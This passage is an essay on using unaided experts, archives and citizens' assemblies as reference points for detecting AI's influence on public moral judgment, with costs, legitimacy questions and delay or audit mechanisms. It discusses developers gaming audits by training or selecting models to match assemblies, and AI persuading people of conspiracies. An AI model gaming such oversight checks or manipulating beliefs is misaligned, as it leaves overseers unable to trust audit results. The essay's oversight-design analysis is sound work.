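An expert who works without AI for a fifth of the year, or about nine working weeks, loses 10 per cent of their output if AI doubles their productivity and 18 per cent if it multiplies it by ten. The loss can't exceed 20 per cent, however good AI becomes.

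An illustrative estimate for a whole reserve starts with 40 ethicists who each spend a fifth of their time working without AI, which adds up to eight full-time jobs. If careers last 25 years, the reserve needs 1.6 new members a year, and if each trains for four years without AI, there will be six or seven trainees at any time. Two more people to teach and write the tests bring the total to about 16 full-time jobs. At 1,700 hours a year and METR's original rate of $150 an hour, the reserve would cost roughly $4 million a year, less than France spent on its climate convention. Reserves in ten fields would cost a country about $40 million a year.

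Money alone won't attract ambitious people to the reserve. Members will produce less than colleagues who use AI all year, so employers would also have to count time in the reserve towards promotion. Practising without AI may also harm other people. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, which found that detection rose by 4 percentage points at US veterans' clinics that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that didn't. At that rate, a doctor practising without AI might miss adenomas that the software would have helped to find in about four of every 100 patients. Ethicists can avoid this problem more easily by practising on old cases or by writing their own opinion before they read the AI's.

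### Judging a better reasoner

Even a well-funded reserve may stop being useful once AI is clearly better than its members. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74 for those who couldn't. That difference could easily be chance, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92.

Sánchez offers a possible explanation, which the trial didn't test. When AI marks a spot on a bowel scan, a doctor can check the spot by looking at it. When AI offers a diagnosis, checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently, so people can't easily tell when to accept advice that is better than their own judgment. A moral conclusion is more like a diagnosis than a marked spot. If this is right, it would also weaken the proposed survey of philosophers before a handoff.

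Finding an argument convincing isn't a good test either. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The model could persuade people to believe the conspiracies. Experts should be harder to mislead in their own field, but an AI that reasons better than they do could presumably make bad arguments more convincing.

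In mathematics, people can avoid this problem by using a program such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Someone who can't follow the proof can still rely on the result, provided the formal statement means what they think it means. Experts then need to check only the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

A program can check the logic of a moral argument too, but most moral disputes are about premises. Lean would accept a valid argument for closing the farms that started from "a trout's pain matters as much as a dog's", and it would also accept a valid argument for keeping them open that started from the opposite premise. No program can determine which premise is true. Experts can still check parts of the AI's case, such as whether the studies it cites exist and whether it applies its principles consistently, but all of these checks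 could miss an error in how much weight the AI gives to a fish's pain.

Disagreement between an expert and an AI can be useful even when the expert is usually the one who is wrong. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right, while an expert gets 800 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 230 questions, and the AI will be right on 190 of them. Letting the expert overrule the AI would raise errors from 50 to 200. But the 230 disagreements include 40 of the AI's 50 errors, so a careful review of those questions could find most of its mistakes.

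Expert review becomes less worthwhile as the AI improves. If the AI made only one mistake in 1,000 cases, the same expert would still disagree with it in about 200 of them, and on average fewer than one of those disagreements would reveal an error. In medicine or engineering, people can see this from the results and stop paying for the reviews. In ethics, nobody has an independent count of the AI's mistakes, so 200 disagreements could mean that the experts have fallen behind the AI or that the AI has gone badly wrong.

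## Who could rightly speak as a reference point

A reference point can be accurate without having authority. It is accurate if it faithfully shows what people conclude without AI, and it has authority if people ought to heed it even when they think it is wrong. A panel of unaided experts might be right about fish and still lack the authority to close a fish farm. A foreign marine biologist may know more about fish than anyone in the fish-farming country but has no vote there, while a citizen who has never thought about fish does.

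How much authority a source needs depends on how people use it. A smoke alarm needs no authority because it only prompts people to look for a fire, but a fire officer needs legal authority to order everyone out of a building.

A source used only for comparison also doesn't need to be as accurate as one that can block decisions. Suppose an assembly that met without AI opposes a ban that the AI-assisted public favours. Passing a mistaken ban and blocking a good one would each be 100 times as bad as the burden of holding an inquiry that reliably finds mistakes. The inquiry is worth holding if the disagreement means there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the ban is a mistake. Blocking the ban is better than passing it only if that chance is above 50 per cent.

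Authority can also come in degrees. *Dead Hand Arguments and Constitutional Interpretation* (Samaha, 2008) argues that a theory of why a constitution has authority can help gauge how strong that authority is compared with that of other sources of law. A country could similarly give a reference point enough weight to prompt an inquiry, but not enough to overrule parliament.

Many people seem to want citizens' assemblies to have a limited, advisory role. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports an experiment in which 6,057 people in the US, Ireland and Finland chose between pairs of imaginary assemblies. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose an assembly if its decisions were binding than if it only advised elected officials. The effect is modest, and 40 to 50 per cent of respondents in each country had never heard of such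 bodies, but the pattern was similar in all three countries.

Goldberg and colleagues also describe an objection by the philosopher Cristina Lafont. People outside an assembly can't know whether its members share their goals, so binding decisions would require outsiders to defer blindly, especially after the members had changed their minds. Deliberation is supposed to change minds, so this is a serious problem for an assembly with binding power. If outsiders only compare the assembly's conclusion with their own, they can read the members' reasons and reject them.

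### Archives and the dead hand

Constitutional lawyers have long argued about why people should obey rules made by the dead, which they call the "dead hand" problem. In a 1789 letter, *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson held that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have a right to use it without owning it outright. He thought the dead had no rights or powers over it.

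The political theorist Jon Elster compared a constitution to the ropes that held Odysseus to his mast while the Sirens sang. A society that fears it will be led astray can bind itself in advance. The comparison could also support giving power to an archive, with persuasive AI systems as the Sirens. But Pettys, in *Popular Constitutionalism and Relaxing the Dead Hand*, points out that Odysseus bound only himself, while a constitution's framers bind other people, and that what the framers wanted is often unclear. Pettys borrows an example from Jeremy Waldron, in which a woman torn between faith and doubt asks a friend to take away her sceptical books and later asks for them back. The friend can't tell which request to honour. If a country had stored its values of 2022 and now preferred others, its archivists would likewise be unable to tell which values to honour.

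An archive that ends in 2022 partly avoids the first problem, because many of the people who wrote online in 2021 are still alive and would be constrained by their own earlier opinions. But unlike Odysseus, who asked to be tied to the mast, someone who complained about fish farms on a forum in 2015 never agreed to be bound by the comment, and a child born in 2020 had written nothing by then.

Pettys considers five replies to the dead-hand objection and thinks they all fail. Some of them work better for an archive that people only consult:

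- **The founders were wiser.** Pettys cites the legal scholar Michael Klarman's answer that they held slaves and subordinated women. An archive doesn't need wise authors. It needs authors who wrote before AI could influence them, as a witness who left a meeting early can't have been swayed by the last speaker.
- **Fixed rules bring stability.** Stephen Holmes argued that people govern themselves better if they don't have to keep renegotiating the ground rules. Pettys finds this convincing for the basic structure of government, but not for vague provisions whose meaning people dispute. It might justify a fixed rule about when to consult an archive, but not treating the opinions in it as fixed.
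- **People can amend the constitution, formally or informally.** These are two separate replies. Formal amendment in the US takes more than a simple majority, so a minority can keep an old rule in force. Nobody needs a majority to disregard a comparison.
- **The dead and the living form one nation.** If so, past citizens are part of the people who govern themselves. This might entitle them to a hearing, but it doesn't explain why they should outvote the living.

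James Madison replied to Jefferson that the living benefit from what the dead built. In a passage that *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes, he called these improvements "a charge against the living", which they could satisfy only by carrying out the wishes that came with them. A weaker obligation seems more plausible for moral opinions. People who inherit laws and ideas may owe some attention to those who produced them, but an archive could only partly meet that obligation, since most of the dead never published anything.

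Living people can also present their own views as those of the dead. *Heller & Originalism's Dead Hand* examines a US Supreme Court opinion on gun rights that purports to enforce the decisions of eighteenth-century Americans, and finds signs that it enforces the beliefs of people who lived much later. A campaigner in the fish-farming country could similarly pick the dozen letters from 1975 that best matched their own views. This would be harder if readers had to publish their sampling method before opening the archive.

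### Who accepts an invitation to an assembly

A lottery gives everyone a chance of being invited, but most people who are invited decline. Only 3 per cent of those invited to Belgium's G1000 assembly agreed to attend. In *The Algorithmic Hand*, Peixoto (2025) argues that a deliberative process can't be the source of its own legitimacy, which has to come from the people it left out.

People outside an assembly seem to care who attended it. In an experiment in Ireland, 1,308 people read about an imaginary decision on a basic income that went against their own view. They considered the process fairer if an assembly that mirrored the population had advised parliament. The gain was only about half as large if the assembly had 5 percentage points too many people from the other side, and it vanished at 20 points.

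An assembly that uses AI might put off people who distrust AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, tested this in February 2025 with 1,850 German adults from an online panel. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Three of the descriptions, chosen at random, said that AI would do the task, and the other three said that people would. After each one, participants rated on seven-point scales how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the deliberation to be.

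| | People do the task | AI does the task | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% | −0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) |
| Expect above-midpoint quality | 56.9% | 47.5% | −0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations) |

These effects are small but unlikely to be due to chance. People were especially wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, but they rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking. Of the 761 people who said at least once that they had no interest in taking part, 45 per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

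The effect might fade as people get used to AI, but there is little evidence that it has. In the German data, people who used AI more often were slightly less reluctant to take part, but they expected no better quality. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews more encouraging results from people who had tried it. Participants on Stanford's platform rated automated moderation about as highly as human moderation on several measures, and users of the Habermas Machine almost never felt pushed towards a view. But they had all agreed to take part, so these results can't show how many others stayed away.

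Worry about AI also remains common. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports average ratings of AI's risks just above 5 on a seven-point scale in the US and the UK. The German average was 4.6, though the questions differed.

### Whether people willing to forgo AI are different

An assembly that limits AI may have the opposite bias. In Germany, people who saw large benefits in AI were somewhat more willing to take part when AI did the tasks than when people did, so a ban might discourage some of them from joining. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also argue that this divide cuts across education and social background. If so, an assembly could have the right mix of ages and education levels and still have too many members who dislike AI.

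How much this matters depends on the topic. Suppose half the public is wary of AI, and 6 per cent of wary people accept an invitation, compared with 4 per cent of everyone else. Wary people then make up 60 per cent of the volunteers. If 70 per cent of wary people and 50 per cent of the others support a ban on fish farms, support is 60 per cent among the public and 62 per cent among the volunteers. An assembly of 150 is too small to reveal that gap. But if 90 per cent of wary people and 10 per cent of the others support a ban on AI judges, support is 50 per cent among the public and 58 per cent among the volunteers.

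Organisers could correct this with quotas, but only if they ask about AI directly. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with climate change. They drew 250 panels of 40 people from 1,151 UK survey respondents and compared each panel's levels of concern about the climate with the whole pool's. With a plain lottery, an average of about 3.8 of the 40 seats would have had to go to someone with a different level of concern to match the pool. Quotas for seven traits such as age and education left the figure at 3.8, and adding party support reduced it only to 3.6. Quotas for climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4.

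Even direct quotas can't make volunteers typical in every way. An AI enthusiast who gives up four weekends to work without AI may be more open-minded than other enthusiasts. Organisers could pay people more to attend, and could telephone a sample of those who refused and ask their views on the topic.

### Who sets the question

A government that calls an assembly usually chooses the topic, and can choose one that avoids trouble. The assembly's answer also can't be usefully compared with the AI-assisted public's unless both were answering the same question.

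*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests an AI tool that would let all citizens help set an assembly's agenda. This would take some power away from ministers, but it would bring AI into the process before the first session. Instead, campaigners for and against the ban could agree on the wording, and members could add a question of their own by majority vote.

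### Opening the records

People who weren't in the room also need to be able to see what happened there. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who sat on the governance committee of the 185-member French convention on the end of life, told Democracy Technologies that citizens' conventions lack legitimacy as long as they are "black boxes". She wants outsiders to be able to check which experts the organisers invited, what those experts said and which arguments the members heard.

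Few people will watch three-hour recordings, so the civic technology company Make.org built an AI tool called Panoramic to open the convention's records to the public. It searches the recordings and the final report, selects about 30 to 50 passages, and writes an answer based on them. If the fish-farming country had such a tool, a farmer could ask whether anyone had mentioned job losses.

This kind of AI is compatible with a human-only assembly if organisers switch it on after the vote, but it can still affect what everyone else thinks the members said. David Mas of Make.org acknowledges that Panoramic sometimes misses things. If a tool missed the objections to a ban, readers might conclude that nobody had raised any. Organisers should therefore link each answer to the recording and publish the full record so people can search it without AI.

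Landemore herself complains that Panoramic mostly repeats the experts, because the convention filmed its plenary sessions but apparently not its small groups. Members often don't want to be quoted, and Mas notes that even a transcript without names can reveal who is speaking. He suggests recording the groups and publishing anonymous AI summaries. In an assembly that limits AI, a note-taker could write each group's summary and its members could approve it before leaving.

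### Whether anyone is a moral expert

Peter Singer argued in the 1970s that moral philosophers have some claim to expertise, because they know the arguments, have practised finding mistakes in them and have time to think. These advantages probably help somewhat. But ethicists have no results to be judged by, so universities certify them on the judgment of other ethicists, and a mistake shared by the whole profession could pass from one generation to the next.

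People also tend to treat moral advice differently from other advice. Most patients will take a drug because a doctor recommends it, but someone who gave up eating fish only because a professor called it wrong would seem to lack an understanding of why it might be wrong.

Both problems are less serious if experts offer arguments instead of verdicts, because the public can then examine for itself the flaws they find in an AI's case for the ban. The panel would be harder to pack if supporters and opponents of the ban each nominated half of it from people who had passed a test of finding planted flaws. The panel should also publish its disagreements, because readers learn much more from a seven-to-five split than from a joint statement.

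The public may already see experts as more legitimate advisers than citizens' assemblies. *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared six sources of policy advice in an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. Expert advice raised the perceived legitimacy of a decision more than advice from a citizens' assembly did. Taking advice improved views of the process most among people on the losing side, but it did not make them more willing to accept the outcome. These results may not apply to ethicists, since people may trust experts on tax or transport for their factual knowledge.

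### Whether leaving AI out takes a side

Critics can object that a ban on AI is itself a value judgment. It suits people who distrust AI, and may also suit people who speak well. Mas hopes that AI will help less articulate people put their case. If it does, a discussion without it would favour lawyers and teachers over fish-farm workers. And anyone who thinks AI reasons better than people will think a human-only panel excludes the best-informed participant.

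Defenders can reply that a comparison needs a group that differs only in its use of AI. Doctors who give some patients a placebo aren't opposing the drug. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that people who reflected with an AI tool before a group discussion were more likely to look up outside information. Researchers could see this only because other participants had reflected without the tool.

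The reply works as long as nobody treats the human-only result as the correct one. If the country presumed that the human-only assembly was right until proven wrong, it would be taking a side after all. It could avoid this by publishing the result alongside that of a parallel AI-assisted assembly and having investigators look for mistakes in both. The organisers would also have to give the human-only assembly good human help, such as facilitators who draw out quiet people, because otherwise the comparison would partly measure the effects of poor support.

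### What each source would have to show

| Source | To serve as a comparison | To delay or block a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Custodians can prove the dates, and readers publish their sampling method and say whose views are missing | No conditions seem sufficient |
| Citizens' assembly | Organisers use a lottery with quotas for views on AI, both sides agree on the question, and outsiders can inspect the records | Voters approve the result in a referendum |
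| Experts | Members pass tests without AI, both sides nominate them, and they publish their reasons and disagreements | An elected body appoints them, can remove them, and lets them delay a decision only over specific errors of fact or logic |

An archive should never have the power to block a decision, because the people who wrote it can't hear new evidence and nobody can vote them out. An assembly could acquire that power through a referendum. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, people were about as likely to choose an assembly whose recommendations went to a referendum as one that only advised officials. Peixoto notes that the Irish assembly on abortion gained political force only after voters ratified its proposals.

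But a referendum returns the decision to the AI-assisted public. If chatbots had led most voters in the fish-farming country to favour the ban, those same voters could overrule an assembly that opposed it.

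## Whether reference points would keep their influence

The fish-farming country could run a faultless assembly without AI, publish the result and then make the same decision it would have made anyway. A reference point affects a decision only if people with power receive an accurate account of its result in time and care about it.

### Too slow for the decision

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate met seven times between October 2019 and June 2020 (Courant, 2021, *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*). Sharma and colleagues used a volume of 100 million conversations a day to illustrate scale. At that rate, people would have about 27 billion conversations with an AI system in those nine months. An assembly checking one version of a model might also report after the developer had replaced it. Developers made at least three such replacements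 during the year of WildChat conversations.

AI also speeds up the work around a decision. In Cambridge, an AI tool cut the time needed to analyse responses to public consultations by about half, according to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. But AI can't halve the time that 150 people need to hear one another out. If AI let officials draft the fish-farming bill in three weeks instead of a year, an assembly that would have reported before the bill was ready would instead report long after it.

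But governments cause much of the delay. An Irish assembly recommended in 2024 that the state stop treating drug possession for personal use as a crime. A parliamentary committee did not agree until June 2026, and the government had not yet decided, as MyJoyOnline's *Ireland considers health-led approach as committee pushes for drug possession decriminalisation* reports. Officials could use AI to respond faster without affecting the assembly's independence.

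Organisers can also use smaller bodies. Citizens' juries have averaged 34 members and met for about four days, according to Česnulaitytė in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. Even four days is too long in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits beforehand. For example, it might let officials close farms for 90 days during a disease outbreak but not destroy the last breeding stock of a species.

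### Unread, filtered or written off

An archive of letters from 1975 will be unchanged even if nobody opens it for twenty years. A reserve of experts would not survive the same neglect, because members whom nobody consults will stop practising and young people will stop joining.

People may also think they have consulted a reference point when they have read only an AI summary of it. A busy minister won't read 149 recommendations if a chatbot can reduce them to five lines. If the summary is unfair, the minister has no reason to suspect it. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a small group that ignored the AI kept an accurate view while its weight in the AI's summary shrank almost to nothing.

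Sponsors can lose interest too. In early 2026 the Swiss canton of Geneva cancelled an assembly on democracy shortly before it was due to begin, although a thousand people had registered. Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy* (2026) adds that Germany's federal government abolished its citizen participation unit in 2025. Brussels and Wallonia have launched no new committees that include citizens chosen by lot since 2024, even though they have a legal basis for them.

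The wider figures are less bleak. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 deliberative processes in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023. The annual number peaked at 62 in 2021 and averaged 43 over the next two years, still far above 1990s levels. But only 19 of the cases the OECD collected were permanent.

An endowment would protect a source from changes of government. If investments return 3 per cent a year after inflation, an archive that costs €300,000 a year would need an endowment of €10 million. A yearly assembly costing €1.8 million, the average Česnulaitytė gives, would need €60 million.

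Finally, people may hear an assembly's result and dismiss it. The political scientist Rikki Dean told Swissinfo that many people increasingly see assemblies as a left-wing project, and that assemblies become less representative when right-wing voters stay away for this reason. An assembly that limits AI could similarly get a reputation for being backward. AI enthusiasts would then decline to attend, which would make its results less representative and the reputation more deserved.

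Critics can already cite *Citizens’ Assemblies* (Webb, 2025), a report for the think tank Policy Exchange. It found that voters rejected an assembly's recommendation in 58 per cent of the cases that went to a popular vote (ten of 17), and that assemblies were on average 25 percentage points more progressive than voters. Seventeen cases are too few to show that assemblies predict popular votes worse than a coin toss, and an assembly that always matched the public would be useless for comparison. The consistent progressive lean is a more serious problem because it predates chatbots. If unaided assemblies usually end up more progressive than the public, investigators have to allow for that before they attribute any gap to AI.

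### What governments did with assemblies

Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016–17 is the best-known success. Glennon (2024) recounts in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* that 64 per cent of its members favoured abortion without restriction, and 66 per cent of voters then backed a constitutional change in 2018. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because members were choosing a law, while voters were deciding whether to remove the constitutional obstacle to one. Glennon attributes the assembly's influence to an existing consensus for change, a detailed proposal and a good connection to politicians. A parliamentary committee broadly endorsed the proposal, and the government told voters what law it would pass if they agreed.

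*Deliberating on Climate Action* reports that members of France's climate convention approved 149 measures and that President Macron committed to follow 146 of them. But the government dropped a planned referendum, and critics complained that the climate law of July 2021 discarded or weakened many of the proposals, as Verfassungsblog notes.

Estimates of how many of the convention's proposals France adopted vary widely. The campaign group European Alternatives counted 15, or about 10 per cent, by mid-2021. Slugger O'Toole's *What a genuine citizens' assembly needs* (2026) gives 58 per cent in full or in part. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that the government had implemented 20 per cent and adopted another 51 per cent in modified form. Some of the difference comes from when the counts were made, but much depends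 on how generously one counts modified proposals. For example, if an assembly proposed to end fish farming by 2035 and the government promised to review it in 2035, a generous count could treat the proposal as adopted in modified form.

The Irish assembly had the easier task, since it dealt with one subject on which opinion was already moving. A list of 149 measures, like the French convention's, lets a government choose the ones it likes. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the French government preferred incentives to regulation, and detailed proposals to vague ones. They also found that the convention put some ideas on the political agenda for the first time, which a count of adopted measures doesn't capture.

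Ireland's later record suggests that its success owed more to these conditions than to anything special about Irish assemblies. An assembly on gender equality made 45 recommendations, including stronger constitutional support for carers. The government weakened the wording so that the state would only "strive to support" care within families. In March 2024, voters rejected that amendment and another on the definition of the family, each by at least two to one. In the Irish Times, the political scientist David Farrell partly blames the government's dismissal of the assembly's wording (Farrell (2024)). Equality by Lot's *Irish citizen assembly process terminates in rejection by referendum* (2024) reproduces a Guardian report in which Eoin O'Malley, who helped to pioneer Irish assemblies, instead blames state-funded campaign groups, which he thinks have captured the process. Farrell denies this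 and adds that governments have ignored or rejected dozens of other recommendations over a decade.

The best systematic figures come from Spain, where Font and co-authors (2018) followed proposals from 39 local participation processes held between 2007 and 2011. Local authorities fully implemented 36 per cent of the proposals, partly implemented or changed about 32 per cent, and rejected about 32 per cent. The table shows how the estimated chance of full implementation varied.

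| | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians and officials | Both strongly support it: 46% | One or neither does: 17% |
| Cost | Low: 49% | High: 24% |
| Existing practice | Unchallenged: 42% | Challenged: 26% |
| Quality of the process | Facilitators, consultants and good information: 45% | None of these: 24% |
| Type of process | Residents allocate a budget: 51% | All other types: 30% |

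Most of these processes were not assemblies chosen by lot, and many proposals were small. The adoption rates may also be too high, because badly run processes left few records and local officials supplied some of the information. Still, the pattern is discouraging for reference points, which matter most when they contradict what the authorities want. Font and co-authors suspect that many of the successful proposals would have gone ahead anyway.

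Their result on budgets is more encouraging. Authorities that let residents allocate money have usually committed it in advance, and residents often monitor the spending. A government could likewise commit to a response before it knows what an assembly will conclude.

### From publication to a veto

Publication is the weakest power, and all three sources could have it. It costs little once the result exists, but a government can release the result the day before a holiday, or bury it in a 600-page report that readers will ask a chatbot to summarise. One defence is to have members write a one-page version that nobody needs summarised. Citizens' initiative reviews do something similar: a small panel studies a proposal that is going to a popular vote and writes a brief statement for voters, at an average cost of about €89,000 according to Česnulaitytė. Posting the statement to five million households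 at 50 cents each would add €2.5 million.

A duty to reply requires the government to give reasons. DemocracyNext's *After the Assembly* recommends a public response that justifies each rejection, a progress report after three months and further reports every six. If an official spent two days on each of 149 recommendations, the first response would take about 300 working days, or less than a year and a half. Governments can evade the duty by accepting recommendations "in principle" or by having AI write fluent refusals. openDemocracy's *Scrutiny and citizens’ assemblies* points out that deadlines for a response are common but don't settle who will scrutinise it. Assembly members could meet again for a day to judge whether the replies answer their recommendations. Experts could do the same, but an archive would need living readers to argue for what it contains.

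Paris went further than replying to its permanent citizens' assembly, whose role has been in the city council's rules since 2021. In July 2024 the council passed a bill on homelessness that the assembly had written. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues) describes three meetings at which members, politicians and officials turned 43 ideas into 20 measures. This is a good way to get proposals adopted, but it is risky for a reference point because officials who use AI would help write the conclusion. An assembly that limits AI should publish its own text before any such meeting.

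A regular audit of AI's influence would compare aided and unaided judgments every year on the same kinds of question. It could use archives to find arguments that have disappeared, experts to find flaws in AI's reasoning, and assemblies to gauge overall judgments. Detecting a shift of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale takes about 1,200 people. Eight full assemblies would cost nearly €15 million. Thirty-six citizens' juries at €67,000 each would cost about €2.4 million but would have less time to deliberate. A developer could try to influence which questions the auditors ask, or adjust its model on those questions alone. Auditors could draw the questions by lot from a long list and keep them secret until the test. They should not depend on developers for money or access.

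A delay would apply when an assembly and the AI-assisted public disagree about something irreversible. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Chwalisz proposes a related rule that would require public deliberation before some costly long-term projects. The main drawback of a delay is losing the good that a sound decision would have done in the meantime. Suppose a sound decision brings one unit of benefit a year, a mistaken one does one unit of harm a year for fifty years, and a six-month inquiry catches half of all mistakes. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 2 per cent. If the country could undo the mistake after a year, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent, which is a good reason to reserve delays for decisions with lasting effects.

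Governments could evade the rule by calling a decision reversible, splitting it into small steps or declaring an emergency. Opponents of a decision could abuse the rule by packing an assembly to create a disagreement. A court could decide which decisions qualify, and the law could allow only one delay per decision. Assemblies are best placed to trigger a delay, with experts limited to pointing out specific errors of fact or logic.

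A veto would be hard to ignore. Julien Vrydagh, a Belgian researcher quoted by Swissinfo, suggests that parliaments would have to work with assemblies that could veto bills. But a veto could permanently block a good decision, and it would make members a tempting target, since changing six votes in an assembly of 150 split 80 to 70 would reverse the result. Of the three sources, only an assembly backed by a referendum could justify a veto. A delay gives most of the same protection with much less risk.

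### When the assembly and the public disagree

Suppose the fish-farming bill would close every farm and end the breeding of a trout that took sixty years to develop. Polls show that 60 per cent of the AI-assisted public support it. In an assembly that met without AI, 63 of the 150 members, or 42 per cent, support it. The 18-point gap is too large to come from chance in selecting the members, and past assemblies have tended to differ from the public in the opposite direction.

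The government publishes both results on the same day, and a six-month delay begins. The delay applies only to steps that can't be undone, so farms may start to close while a state hatchery keeps the trout alive. In the first month, investigators look for ordinary explanations, such as different wording or a one-sided briefing.

They then draw two new groups of 150 from the same pool of volunteers. Both hear the same experts over a long weekend, but only one is allowed to use AI. With groups this size, they can reliably detect a difference of about 16 points. If both end near 42 per cent, using AI during deliberation makes little difference, and the public may simply have thought about the bill less than the groups did. Years of earlier conversations with AI could still have influenced the public.

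If the group with AI ends near 60 per cent instead, investigators know that AI made a difference but not whether it helped. They list the arguments that only this group heard, and experts check each one without AI. The decisive argument might rest on the flawed painkiller study, in which case the AI-assisted group relied on a mistake. But if it came from a sound study that the human experts had overlooked, the unaided assembly made the mistake, and its members should hear about the study from an independent scientist and vote again. A change in their vote would not prove much by itself, since bad arguments also persuade people, so investigators should rely on the specific error to show which side was wrong.

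There may be no such error. Both groups might accept the same facts and still disagree about how much a trout's pain matters compared with a farmer's livelihood. No inquiry could then show which group was wrong. Parliament would have to choose, and it could close the farms but keep paying for the hatchery, so that a later generation could choose differently.

### Training a model to match the reference point

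A developer embarrassed by the 18-point gap might train its next model until people who used it agreed with unaided assemblies. The gap would disappear, but the agreement would no longer be evidence that the model's values were sound. In the earlier example with invented numbers, agreement from an unaided group raised confidence in an AI system's values from 50 to 76 per cent. A model trained to match the group will agree with it whether or not its values are sound, so its agreement should leave confidence at 50 per cent.

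Hewitt and colleagues warn against using *DeliberationBench* as a training target. They want people to investigate large differences one at a time, especially those that benefit the company that made the model. They also expect their polls to go out of date. They left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. A model trained to match old polls could therefore preserve opinions that the participants would no longer hold.

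Developers can spoil the comparison without training on it directly. If a company tests 20 versions of a model that match the assemblies only by chance, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. The company could release that version and truthfully report its score. Published results can also enter the training data with other text from the web.

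A developer should still act on what an investigation finds. If its model misreported the painkiller study, it should correct the mistake. But auditors should then stop using that question to test the model, just as teachers don't set an exam that students have already seen. They could also test each model on assemblies held after its training ended, before anyone publishes the assemblies' results. A few weeks of secrecy would be enough, and each assembly could then open its records as usual.

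### Whether influence will fade anyway

Reference points could lose their influence even if everyone acted in good faith. As AI improves, more of its disagreements with unaided people will come from the people's mistakes, so ignoring the unaided view will usually be right. Each delay that ends with the original proposal going ahead will make the next one harder to defend, especially if rival countries don't wait. Assemblies will fill with people who have talked to AI since childhood, and the AI-assisted public will elect the parliaments that can repeal any protection for reference points.

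This argument is persuasive about everyday decisions. A country that had to wait nine months for an assembly before every change to its fishing quotas would soon stop holding assemblies. But a reference point doesn't need much influence over everyday decisions if it has some over the few that are very hard to reverse, such as a permanent handoff to AI, a constitutional change that later majorities could not undo, or the repeal of the protection itself. Two assemblies a year would cost about €3.6 million at the average cost per assembly, and a decision meant to last for centuries can usually wait nine months for one.

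Parliament could still break its own rule, but it would have to do so openly, on a decision that people were already watching. The plan's bigger gap is that some lasting changes never come to a vote. If people gradually stopped caring about fish, or about making such decisions themselves, over thirty years of conversations, there would be no bill to delay. Only a regular audit would have much chance of detecting the change, and someone would have to keep funding it through all the years it found nothing.
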